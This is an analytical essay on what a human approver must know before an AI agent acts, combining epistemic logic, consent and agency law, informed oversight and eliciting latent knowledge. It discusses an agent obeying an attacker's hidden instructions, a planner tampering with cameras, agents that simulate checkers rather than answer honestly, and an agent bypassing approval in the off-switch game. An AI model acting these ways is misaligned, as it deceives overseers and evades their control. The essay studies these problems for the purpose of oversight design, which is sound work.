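Even knowledge "at the moment of approval" can depend on memory. Van der Meyden and Vardi use the complete-history model, also called perfect recall. In one of their examples, an agent flips a switch at every step and sees only an unreliable light. If the switch starts in the on position, the agent can work out the switch's current position from whether it has made an odd or even number of observations. But a program that flips the switch at every step needs only one internal state, so the agent can know the position according to its history even though the program stores neither the count nor the position.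 They fix this by requiring the agent to report what it knows at each step, which it can do only if its internal state keeps the information. A designer could similarly ask the approver to state the material facts when approving.

*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* recommends proving secrecy for parties with perfect recall, because a designer shouldn't rely on them to forget. For a knowledge requirement, the cautious assumption is that the approver does forget, so the approver's local state should include little beyond what is on the screen.

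Facts can also change between approval and execution. Tying the approval to an exact version of report.csv protects against later edits, but no similar method can keep outside facts from changing. The auditor's contract, for example, might end an hour after the approval. Such facts need a separate condition that lets the agent act on an approval only if every listed fact still has the value it had at the time of approval. This condition doesn't mention the approver's knowledge, so an inspector can check it on a complete record of one run. But to be sure of obeying it, the agent must know at the time of sending that no listed fact has changed.

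### Several approvers

If a group must approve an action, the rule has to specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose a company must keep its northern division's figures from the southern division's auditor. One approver knows that report.csv holds northern totals but not who will receive it. The other knows that the recipient is the southern auditor but not what the file contains. Neither sees anything wrong, so both approve.

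| Who must know | Formula for a fact $\varphi$ | Does this approval comply? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approver | $K_1\varphi\lor K_2\varphi$ | No |
| Each approver | $K_1\varphi\land K_2\varphi$ | No |
| The group, if its members pooled their information | $D_{\{1,2\}}\varphi$ | Yes |

Here $\varphi$ is "a division's figures will go to the wrong auditor". Huang and van der Meyden define pooled knowledge, which logicians call distributed knowledge, as what holds at every point that no member of the group can rule out. A group can have it without its members talking to each other. Under this definition, adding approvers makes it easier to meet a rule that requires only pooled knowledge of $\varphi$, but harder to meet one that requires each approver to know $\varphi$.

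If the list contains "whose figures the file holds" and "who will receive it" as separate items, the two approvers comply with a rule that, for each item, *some* approver must know it, even though each of them knows only one. To prevent the mistake, the rule must require at least one approver to know every item, or the list must include the forbidden combination as an item. Common knowledge is necessary only if the approvals must be simultaneous.

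### The approver who refuses everything

An approver can always satisfy every version by never approving, because the first part of the implication is then never true. A requirement to know the fact at all times, however, can be impossible to meet. In van der Meyden and Vardi's example, if the switch may start in either position and the light is off, the agent can't know the switch's position at time 0, whatever it does.

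For version 1, the designer could require the approver to approve a request exactly when the approver knows it is safe. Van der Meyden and Vardi show that implementing a knowledge-based program amounts to meeting a specification of this form. Such a specification makes a party act as soon as its information allows, like a robot that must stop as soon as it knows it has reached its goal. But if the screen never shows what the file contains, the approver never knows that the request is safe and can comply by refusing forever. So the designer must also require that the approver receives this information.

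The "exactly when" form would be a mistake for versions 2 and 3, because an approver who knew that the file held raw rows would have to approve it. Those versions need only the requirement that the information arrives:

$$\Box\Big(\mathit{request}\Rightarrow\Diamond\bigwedge_{o\in O}(K_h\,\mathit{could}(o)\lor K_h\neg\mathit{could}(o))\Big)$$

The approver remains free to refuse after learning the answers.

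| Version | What it guarantees | How to meet it without real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1: knows that the action is safe | No approval of an unsafe action | Refuse everything, or leave misbehaviour out of the model |
| 2: knows whether each listed fact holds | No approval in ignorance of a listed fact | As for version 1, or list only facts that are obvious from any request |
| 3: knows whether each listed outcome could follow | No approval in ignorance of a listed risk | As for version 1, or list only vague outcomes that are always possible |
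| 3, in a wider system | The same, without relying on the agent's good behaviour | Refuse everything, or display a full log that nobody reads |
| 3, in a wider system, with information guaranteed | The same, and every request comes with the necessary information | Display a full log that nobody reads |

The unread log survives every repair because $K_h$ stands for implicit knowledge.

### Why one run is not enough, and the contrast with secrecy

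A single run can show a violation of version 1, because an approver who approves an unsafe action can't have known that it was safe. To prove a violation of version 2, an investigator needs two moments of approval at which the approver has the same local state, but a listed fact is true at one and false at the other. These moments can come from different possible runs, and they must if the approver's local state includes the time.

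Computer scientists call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. According to Halpern, conditions on individual runs are the special case that still hold both when runs are removed from a system and when systems are combined. Version 2 still holds when runs are removed but can fail when systems are combined. Removing runs leaves the approver fewer possibilities to rule out, so a procedure that passes in one system also passes in any system containing only some of its runs. The designer can therefore test the procedure in a system that includes many kinds of misbehaviour, without knowing which of them the agent is actually capable of.

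Requiring approval *whenever* the approver knows that an action is safe loses this advantage. Halpern describes a program that increases $y$ if it knows that $x=0$. If the program can't read $x$, then $y$ never changes when $x$ could have any value, but increases forever when $x=0$ is the only possibility. Similarly, an approver who rightly refuses when the screen is blank would have to approve if the model contained only honest agents.

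Secrecy is also a condition on sets of runs, but it forbids knowledge, while version 2 requires it. Under the strictest definition in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, one party keeps its state secret from another if the second can never rule out any of the first's possible states. Version 2 requires the approver to rule out every state that would change the answer to a listed question. If a modeller leaves out a run, the parties can appear to know more at the remaining points than they really do, which can make a secrecy check fail when it should pass and a check of version 2 pass when it should fail.

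One screen can satisfy both kinds of requirement. In the same work on secrecy, a designer can choose to protect only part of a party's state. For example, the approver's screen could show that the agent copied invoice rows but hide the amounts. The approver would then know whether the file holds totals without learning the amounts.

*A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (2026) reports another definition, in which a fact is a party's secret if that party knows it and nobody else does. Under version 2, no listed fact can be the agent's secret when the approver approves. If nobody knows a listed fact, it is nobody's secret, but version 2 still forbids approval until the approver learns it.

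## Deciding which facts are material

Someone has to write the list of facts or outcomes that versions 2 and 3 of the requirement refer to. If the list omits what the file contains, an approver can comply without knowing it, but if it includes every cell, nobody can comply in a reasonable time. Courts have dealt with the same problem in medicine, where doctors must decide which risks to mention, and in business, where people approve what others have done on their behalf. In both areas, courts call the facts that belong on the list "material", but they define the word in several ways.

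### What a doctor must tell a patient

Under the professional standard, doctors decide which facts must be disclosed. The training text *Professional Practice Standard of Disclosure* quotes the standard from a 1960 Kansas case, in which a patient suffered serious side effects from radiation after a doctor failed to warn her of the risks. Under it, a doctor owes the patient "those disclosures which a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances. In the invoice case, a fact would be material if competent designers of approval screens would normally display it. If most display only a file name and a recipient, the contents of report.csv are not material.

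The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon had operated on the spine of a nineteen-year-old with back pain without mentioning a roughly one percent risk of paralysis, because he thought the warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. The patient became paralysed after the operation and a fall in hospital. The court doubted that doctors had any real custom about which risks to disclose, and suspected that witnesses would present their own opinions as custom. It also objected that the standard let doctors decide how much patients could know about a choice that was the patients' to make.

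The court replaced it with the reasonable-patient standard. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably give it weight when deciding whether to forgo the treatment. Several risks can be material together even if none would be alone. Doctors don't have to mention dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection, or dangers the patient has already discovered. Experts still testify about what the risks are, but a jury doesn't need them to judge whether a risk matters to a patient. Similarly, engineers are the right people to say whether an agent might copy raw rows into a file, but they have no special authority on whether that should matter to the approver.

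A third standard would require disclosure of whatever the particular patient would find significant. The D.C. Circuit thought this would be best for patients but unfair to doctors, who can't know what each patient thinks. The UK Supreme Court adopted a compromise in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), under which a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that the particular patient would. The second condition comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and had an operation that could blind the other.

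The second half can matter in the invoice case. Many business owners wouldn't mind if report.csv held raw rows, because auditors routinely look at invoices. A user who has said "summary totals only" evidently does mind, and the agent has that instruction. (The American test could give the same answer by treating the instruction as part of the user's position.) If an employee approves on the user's behalf, the user's concerns should still determine the list, because the employee is there to protect those concerns.

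Both courts also refused to make disclosure depend on whether the patient asks. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* explained that the patients who know least about the risks most need the information and are least able to ask for it. An approval screen that puts the file's history behind a "details" button has the same weakness, because approvers have no reason to click it unless they already suspect a problem with the file.

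### How the description of a fact changes the answer

Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This is an emergency for the mother, but it seldom causes lasting injury to the baby. The risk of a nerve injury to the baby's arm was about 1 in 500, and the risk of brain damage or death was much smaller. Her doctor believed that most women who were told the shoulders might get stuck would ask for a caesarean, so she didn't mention it, and the baby was injured.

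The trial judge asked how Mrs Montgomery would have reacted to a very small risk of grave injury, and found that she would have gone ahead with a vaginal birth. The Supreme Court asked how she would have reacted to the much larger risk of the emergency that could cause such an injury, and concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean.

A designer should list intermediate events that the user cares about for their own sake, as well as final harms. Listing only final harms could repeat the trial judge's mistake. Suppose report.csv holds raw invoice rows. Sending it to the auditor is unlikely to let a competitor obtain the invoice amounts, because several other things must also go wrong, and an approver might reasonably accept that risk. But the auditor would almost certainly receive the raw rows, which the user forbade.

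The Supreme Court added that whether a risk is material depends on its nature, its effect on the patient's life, the benefits of the treatment and the alternatives, as well as its probability. For an approver, one important alternative is often having the agent redo the work. If the agent can regenerate a file of totals in a few seconds, even a small risk in the current file may be worth knowing about.

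### Approving what someone else has done

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The user in the invoice case corresponds to the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which contains part of an influential summary of the American rules, defines agency as a relationship between persons, so its rules apply to software only by analogy.

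Section 8.06 covers consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as passing on the principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. An AI agent that copies raw rows because of an attacker's hidden instructions does something similar. The principal's consent excuses the conduct only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all the material facts. A fact is material if it would reasonably affect the principal's judgment and the agent knows, has reason to know or should know that it would. The section requires the agent to disclose these facts but doesn't require the principal to have understood them.

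Section 4.06, which covers ratification (approving an unauthorised act after it has happened), is stricter. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2018), a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts is not bound, unless they were aware that they lacked that knowledge and chose to ratify anyway. *Section 198 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* similarly makes a ratification invalid if the person's knowledge of the facts is "materially defective", and the model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

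In the formal model, approvers are always aware of their own ignorance, so the exception to section 4.06 would cover every ignorant approver and the rule would protect nobody.

A knowledge rule can also reward people for not looking. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Servs* (2018), a man sued over an unwanted text message advertising loans. One marketing company had an agency relationship with the firm responsible for the message, but the court held that the company had not ratified the firm's illegal conduct, because it knew neither about the violation nor of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate further. Had it known of such facts, it could not have relied on its ignorance. Similarly, if the approval screen shows that a file of "totals" is forty megabytes, an approver who ignores the size could be bound by the approval without knowing that the file holds raw rows.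 That is a sensible way to decide who is liable for a mistake, but it doesn't prevent the auditor from receiving the rows.

The approval must also refer to specific conduct. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money, but the court held that taking it did not clearly amount to ratification, since the client had not signed any statement to that effect. By the same reasoning, clicking "send report.csv" doesn't show that the approver accepted the copying of raw rows.

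Permission given in advance can be much less specific than ratification. DeMott points out that a principal may authorise an agent in general terms, without considering each deal. An approval screen falls between the two, because the agent has already built the file but hasn't sent it. It seems closer to ratification, since the approver could learn what is in that particular file.

### Corporate approvals

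Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which protects certain deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest, explicitly accepts either disclosure or knowledge. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) rewrote the section, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the new version in February 2026. For deals that don't involve a controlling stockholder, a board's approval gives protection if the material facts "are disclosed or are known to all members" of the board or of a committee. A majority of the directors without a personal interest must also vote for the deal, and the board or committee must act in good faith and without gross negligence. An informed and uncoerced vote of disinterested stockholders also gives protection. A deal that is fair to the company and its stockholders needs neither approval, so in that case the legal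 test, like the plain safety rule, is about the deal itself.

Because the condition requires "all members" to know the facts, directors who each know a different part of them don't satisfy it, even if together they know everything.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026) applied the new section to the sale of a sweetener company. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, the chief executive leaked confidential information to his father's firm, which then bid for the company. The court found that the board met the knowledge requirement because it knew about the family relationship. But the court refused to dismiss the case on the basis of the board's approval, because the board may have been grossly negligent. It had restored the chief executive's access to confidential papers even though he had refused to promise not to share more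 information. Version 2 of the knowledge requirement has the same limit, since an approver can know every listed fact and still make a reckless decision.

The stockholders' vote failed for a different reason. Holders of about 81 percent of the eligible shares approved the sale, but the company had told them that it had given the chief executive no information about the sale process. The complaint alleged that he had received board papers and heard a report on his father's bid. Under Delaware law, a vote is informed if the company's disclosures contain all material information and do not materially mislead. The court examined what the company told the stockholders and did not need to find out what each of them understood.

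| Rule | What it demands | Is a clear report enough if the approver never reads it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's duty, D.C. Circuit | Reasonable disclosure | Yes |
| Doctor's duty, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* | Reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware of the risks | Only if the doctor took that care |
| Consent to disloyal conduct, section 8.06 | Disclosure | Yes |
| Ratification, section 4.06 | Knowledge | No, unless the principal knew that it was approving without the facts |
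| Board approval, section 144 | Facts disclosed or known to all members | Yes, but the board may be grossly negligent |
| Stockholder approval, section 144 | Complete disclosure that does not mislead | Yes |

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations. This duty is to make understanding possible, and it concerns the system in general. An overseer might understand that agents sometimes obey hidden instructions without knowing whether this particular report.csv holds raw rows.

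### Turning the standards into tests

A natural formal test is that a fact is material if learning it could change this approver's decision. Let $I$ be the approver's present information and $d(I)$ the decision he or she would make with it. Write $I+\varphi$ for the same information after learning that $\varphi$ is true. Then $\varphi$ is material if

$$d(I+\varphi)\neq d(I+\neg\varphi).$$

What report.csv contains is material because the approver would send totals but refuse to send raw rows. The test covers both possibilities, so the file's contents are on the list of material facts even in the run where the file holds totals.

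The test fails badly for approvers who approve everything, the people who most need a knowledge requirement. Nothing they could learn would change their decision, so no fact is material, and they satisfy version 2 without reading anything.

This test can also miss facts that matter only together. Suppose a user would refuse to send the file only if an outside contractor had more than a 25 percent chance of receiving invoice amounts. The contractor will receive them if the file holds raw rows and the auditor's address forwards to the contractor, but not otherwise. The user thinks each of these has an independent 10 percent chance of being true, so the risk is 1 percent. Learning either one alone raises the risk to 10 percent, and the user still approves, so neither fact passes the test. Learning both raises it to 100 percent, and the user refuses. The D.C. Circuit raised this objection to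 the view that doctors need only disclose risks that would make the patient refuse, since two risks together might do so when neither would alone.

One repair is to count $\varphi$ as material if it would be decisive given some set of answers $s$ to the other open questions:

$$d(I+s+\varphi)\neq d(I+s+\neg\varphi)\ \text{ for some possible } s.$$

Both facts now pass. But almost any fact can pass this test, because even a trivial one may be decisive in some far-fetched combination of other facts. The test is also laborious. With twenty yes-or-no questions, a designer would have to consider, for each question, up to $2^{19}$ (524,288) combinations of answers to the other nineteen. In practice, the designer would have to limit $s$ to reasonably likely combinations.

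Delaware law drops the condition that the decision must change. As the Delaware Court of Chancery put the test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable stockholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote. One way to formalise this is to let $V(I)$ be the value that a reasonable person in the approver's position would expect from sending the file, given information $I$. A fact is then material if the answer makes a large enough difference to that value:

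$$|V(I+\varphi)-V(I+\neg\varphi)|\geq\delta.$$

This version works for the approver who approves everything, because it is defined in terms of a reasonable person. Both facts in the contractor example are also material under this version if $\delta$ is low enough, since each raises the risk tenfold. The designer has to choose $\delta$. Because $\delta$ measures a difference in value rather than in probability, even a small chance of a disaster can make a fact material.

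Yet it can still miss a combination of facts. In the earlier example, a company must keep its northern division's figures from the southern division's auditor. Suppose the reverse is forbidden too. A single approver doesn't know whose figures the file holds or which auditor will receive it, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The chance of a mistake is 50 percent, and it stays at 50 percent if the approver learns only whose figures they are or only which auditor will receive them. Neither fact alone changes $V$, but together they determine whether the file may be sent. The simplest solution is again to list the combination as a single item.

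The tests also disagree in ordinary cases. The table below compares them in a setting where designers of approval screens customarily show only a file name and a recipient. The third column applies the compromise from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, and the last applies the decision test to one fact at a time.

| Fact and circumstances | Professional practice | Reasonable person or known concern | Would change this approver's decision |
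|---|---|---|---|
| The file may hold raw rows, which the user has forbidden and would refuse to send | Not material | Material | Material |
| The same, but the user now approves everything because of a deadline | Not material | Material | Not material |
| The totals may reveal what the user pays one supplier, which the user has told the agent to keep private | Not material | Material | Material |
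| The same, but the user has never mentioned this concern | Not material | Not material | Material |

The compromise seems the best of the three for oversight. It keeps the contents on the list for an approver in a hurry, and it includes unusual concerns the user has expressed. It misses concerns the user has kept private, but no designer could reliably include those. The professional standard does worst, because a whole industry could meet it by showing very little.

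Even with a good test of materiality, consent law and the knowledge requirement differ on unknown facts. The D.C. Circuit noted that doctors can't disclose a risk they don't know about, so failing to mention it doesn't breach the duty to disclose, though they may be at fault for not having known. Version 2 has no such exception for listed facts that nobody knows.

### Is disclosure enough?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether valid consent requires understanding or only adequate disclosure. The D.C. Circuit measured a doctor's duty by disclosure. A doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met that duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, doesn't fully understand it. Because people can't control what others understand, a rule that depended on understanding would make a careful doctor liable for a patient's inattention.

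A stronger argument for disclosure is based on respect for the person who decides. If consent were valid only with understanding, a patient who misunderstood a leaflet would lose the power to authorise their own treatment, and someone else would have to judge whether they had understood enough. The law generally lets adults make poor decisions about their own lives. In an earlier British case discussed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, one judge accepted that patients may make even unbalanced and irrational judgments about treatment.

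The best argument for requiring understanding is that disclosure is meant to let someone make an informed choice, and information they can't use doesn't help them do that. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* said that the doctor's role is to ensure that the patient understands the condition, the treatment and the alternatives. A doctor doesn't fulfil this role by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) goes further and lists verifying the patient's understanding as a requirement of informed consent.

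Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether the person who disclosed the information did their duty from whether the approval was properly informed. The D.C. Circuit was answering the first question and warned that the phrase "informed consent" can lead people to confuse the two. A designer whose screen clearly says "rows copied unchanged" may be blameless if the approver misreads it, but the approver has still failed to catch the mistake and the auditor still gets the raw rows.

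The right standard for oversight therefore depends on whom the approval protects. If users are risking only their own interests, clear disclosure may be enough, since they are entitled to ignore it. If an employee's approval protects a user, or a user's approval protects suppliers whose prices appear in the invoices, disclosure alone is not enough, because the people at risk didn't choose an approver who doesn't understand. Experiments are needed to measure how often approvers understand what they read.

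Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, brings these ideas into computing with nine criteria for consent where software agents act for people:

- **Objective:** the consent is visible to others, and the person gives it freely.
- **Subjective:** the person is mentally fit, pays attention, has the right beliefs and intentions about consenting, and has true and complete beliefs about the matter.
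- **Practical:** the person meets legal conditions such as a minimum age, the party asking for consent doesn't dominate them, and that party doesn't mislead them.

These criteria are stricter than the knowledge requirement in some respects. An approver who never reads the full log on their screen still counts as knowing its contents, but fails the attention criterion. An approver whose manager threatens to fire them for refusing may know every material fact and still not consent freely.

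The criteria are weaker in another respect, because they require only true beliefs, not knowledge. An approver who sees only a file name and correctly assumes that the file holds totals could pass. The criteria also still need a test of materiality, since "complete" beliefs presumably means beliefs about every relevant fact.

Singh also criticises "notice and choice", the common practice of telling users how a company will use their data and then asking them to agree. People accept whatever terms they see, because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. An approval screen puts similar pressure on the approver if the only alternative to approving is to abandon the task.

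### Choosing not to know

Several of the legal rules let people decline information. A patient may tell the doctor she would rather not discuss the risks, and under section 8.06 an agent need not disclose facts that the principal doesn't wish to know. The formulas for the knowledge requirement have no such exception. Adding one would let a user skip the details of a file that affects nobody else, but it would also let an employee skip a check that is part of the job. A sensible exception would therefore apply only to people whose own interests are at stake.

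An "always approve" button is a broader waiver, since it covers requests that don't exist yet. Under Section 8.06, a principal can consent to a type of act in advance, but only if the principal could reasonably expect acts of that type in the ordinary course of the relationship. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a related problem with personal data. A voice actor who agrees to be recorded for audiobooks can't foresee everything that a system trained on the recordings might later say in the actor's voice. A user who clicks "always approve files for the auditor" can expect more files of totals, but probably doesn't expect one that an attacker has filled with raw invoice rows.

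## Requiring the approver to know what the agent knows

Any list of material facts written in advance may omit one that matters. Suppose the list for the invoice case has two items: who will receive report.csv, and whether it holds totals or raw rows. The agent sums the rows, and the approver knows that the file holds one total per supplier. But one supplier sent only one invoice all year, so its total reveals the amount of that invoice. The agent knows this because it summed the rows, but the approver doesn't. Version 2 of the requirement still allows the approval because this fact isn't on the list.

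An alternative is to define what the approver must know by reference to the agent. Before approving, the approver must know every relevant fact that the agent knows:

$$\Box\Big(\mathit{approve}_h\Rightarrow\bigwedge_{f\in F}(K_af\Rightarrow K_hf)\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the set of relevant facts. It includes the negation of each of its members, so the rule covers bad news as well as good. The designer can describe $F$ in general terms, such as "anything a reasonable user would want to know before sending the file", without foreseeing each fact, because the candidates come from what the agent knows.

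Let $P_h$ be the set of points that the approver can't distinguish from the actual one, and let $P_a$ be the corresponding set for the agent. If every fact counted as relevant, the rule would require $P_h\subseteq P_a$ at each approval. In other words, the approver must be able to rule out every point that the agent can. The agent always knows that the actual point is in $P_a$, so the approver must know this too, and $P_h$ can't contain any point outside $P_a$. Conversely, if $P_h\subseteq P_a$, any fact that is true throughout $P_a$ is also true throughout $P_h$, so the approver knows every fact that the agent knows.

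This strict form is too demanding, because the agent has read every invoice and the approver would therefore have to know every amount. The relative rule still needs a test of materiality, but only to select from the facts the agent knows.

### Where the rule demands more and where it demands less

The table compares the relative rule with the two-item list.

| Situation | Must the approver know it under the fixed list? | Must the approver know it under the relative rule? |
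|---|---|---|
| The agent copied raw rows into the file | Yes | Yes |
| One total covers a single invoice, and the agent knows it | No | Yes |
| Another program put raw rows in the file, and the agent never opened it | Yes | No |
| The auditor's address forwards to a contractor, and the agent doesn't know | No | No |

The third row shows a serious weakness in the rule. An agent that hasn't opened the file knows neither $T$ nor $\neg T$, so the rule lets the approver send raw rows without knowing what they are. A designer could even comply by keeping the agent ignorant, for example by having it open the file only after approval. The designer could also have one agent build the file and another, which knows nothing about it, ask for permission. Counting the pooled knowledge of every program that worked on the task would close this last loophole, but no version of the relative rule covers a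 harm that none of them knows about.

Removing runs from the system can also break the relative rule, whereas version 2 still holds. Suppose the program that writes the file has an old and a new release, and either may write raw rows. The agent sees which release ran, but the approver doesn't. Neither knows what the file holds, so the approver may approve. If a modeller removes the runs in which the new release writes raw rows, the agent knows $T$ whenever the new release runs. The approver still doesn't, so the same approval now breaks the rule. A designer who tests the relative rule in a system with many kinds of misbehaviour therefore can't assume that it still holds once some of them are removed.

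It makes sense to require both a short fixed list and the relative rule. The list covers the facts that the approver must know even if the agent doesn't, and the rule covers whatever else the agent has found out.

### Informed oversight

The relative rule closely resembles a problem that the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls informed oversight. An overseer trains an agent by rewarding actions that seem good. To reward the right ones, the overseer must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Suppose the agent's task is to write an original story, and it copies one from an obscure book. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent may be unable to search every book for the source, and would then reward plagiarism.

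This example shows a gap in the formula. If the overseer has a copy of every book, the story and the library together determine that the story is plagiarised. The overseer then knows this by the formal definition, so the relative rule is met even if the overseer hasn't found the source. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements but only the drone can interpret them as the shapes of nearby objects. Comparing local states shows whether two parties have seen different things, but not whether one can work out more than the other. Informed oversight therefore needs the rule to hold for the approver's explicit knowledge.

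If the overseer knew everything relevant that the agent knows, there would be a simple argument for trusting the agent's choices. The agent picks the action with the highest reward, and the reward is the overseer's estimate of the action's value. The agent has no extra information that would reveal an error in this estimate, so it can't knowingly exploit one. The argument assumes that the agent keeps choosing this way after training.

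Christiano proposes a version of the comparison for uncertain beliefs in *Towards formalizing universality*. Write $\mathbb{E}^h$ for the approver's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^a$ for the agent's and $\mathbb{E}$ for those of an outside observer. The approver's beliefs "dominate" the agent's if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

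$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^h,\mathbb{E}^a)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^h[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^h,\mathbb{E}^a)\big].$$

The approver's beliefs dominate the agent's if an observer still agrees with the approver after hearing what the agent believes. Suppose the approver has seen only a file name and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that report.csv contains raw rows, while the agent that wrote the file puts the chance at 99 percent. Any sensible observer would side with the agent, so the approver's beliefs don't dominate.

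Whether the overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's depends on the observer. Christiano accepts that a company's engineers might trust an overseer whom the product's users wouldn't, because the two groups start from different beliefs. He would prefer a definition that doesn't depend on the observer, but that seems to require an account of justified belief, which he says he doesn't have.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

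In informed oversight, the overseer must be able to find out what the agent knows. A related research problem is how to get the agent to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A planner uses the model to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal calculations may register the tampering even though the predicted footage looks fine. The problem is to train the model to report such facts.

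ARC limits the goal to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers that the model knows. It offered prizes for proposals in 2022 and awarded $70,000 to eight people, but didn't announce a solution. According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning how to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

A solution would help an approver meet the relative rule but wouldn't be enough by itself. The agent may answer every question honestly and still never mention the supplier with one invoice, because the approver didn't ask about it. The rule requires the approver to learn that fact even without asking.

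Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. An agent that wrongly believes that report.csv holds totals can honestly say so. The relative rule doesn't require the approver to share this belief, because it is false and so isn't knowledge.

They then prove that training on answers alone can't guarantee honesty. Suppose a trainer asks an agent what various files hold, and human checkers grade its answers. One possible agent reports what it believes, and another reports what the checkers would conclude. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the first a "direct translator", and *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the second a "human simulator". If the checkers make no mistakes during training, sufficiently capable agents of both kinds give the same answers and earn the same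 reward. Their answers differ later, on a file that would fool the checkers. A training method that selects agents only by their performance in training may therefore produce either one.

The result is worse if the checkers make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is then a simulator, because honest answers lose reward wherever the checkers are wrong.

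The first theorem shows what *may* happen, not how often it does, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the agent's internal workings or otherwise favour honest agents over simulators. But it means that a perfect record of honest answers to questions people can check doesn't establish that the agent will answer honestly when they can't check.

### What it means for a neural network to know something

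In a model made of runs and local states, the definition of knowledge determines whether the agent knows $f$. An agent built on a neural network also has a local state, which includes the text it has read and the numbers it stores. But nobody has a complete list of the runs, and under the definition, the agent would know every consequence of that text, including those the network never computes. The approver would then have to know things the agent hasn't worked out.

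Christiano instead lists several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. One can ask it questions and accept its answers, or assume that it has a goal, such as winning at chess, and infer which beliefs would make its moves sensible. One can also ask how its behaviour would have differed if a fact had been different, which is close to the definition in terms of runs. These methods can give different results, and he wants the overseer's beliefs to be at least as good as those that any reasonable method ascribes to the computation. His main condition for a reasonable method is that it shouldn't itself do the difficult reasoning needed to reach those beliefs. For example, a program that prints "yes" in response to everything doesn't know any theorems, even though it answers correctly when someone asks whether a true one is true.

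Some researchers look for knowledge in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *MechELK* (2026) defines a model as having latent knowledge of an answer if, at some layer, a linear function of the activations scores the correct answer above all the others. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. If the only possible answers are "totals" and "raw rows", and the two produce different activations, some linear function favours the correct one, and reversing its sign gives a function that favours the wrong one. When a person picks the function after seeing the answer, its success reflects what that person knows. A function chosen in advance that gives correct answers to many new questions is much better evidence that the model has the knowledge.

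Testing the approver's knowledge provides evidence only about the questions someone thought to ask. The relative rule covers every relevant fact the agent knows, so showing that an approval complies means showing that the approver knows all of them.

### When the approver sees less than the agent

Two groups of researchers have used simple mathematical models to study what happens when the relative rule fails. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent that shares its user's goals should wait for permission. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent has code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The user sees only the system version and the agent sees only the type of code. All four combinations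 are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. A user on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and should refuse. A user on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and should approve. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

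The pair can do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do without sharing information. Even a perfectly helpful agent with a perfectly rational user therefore has a reason to bypass approval, because the user would decide without knowing what the agent knows.

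If the approval screen shows the type of code, the user approves exactly when the code suits the system. The agent asks every time, and the average becomes $(3+5)/4=2$. More generally, if the agent's observations give no information about the situation beyond what the user's observations give, there is always a best policy in which the agent never acts without asking. The strict form of the relative rule guarantees this condition.

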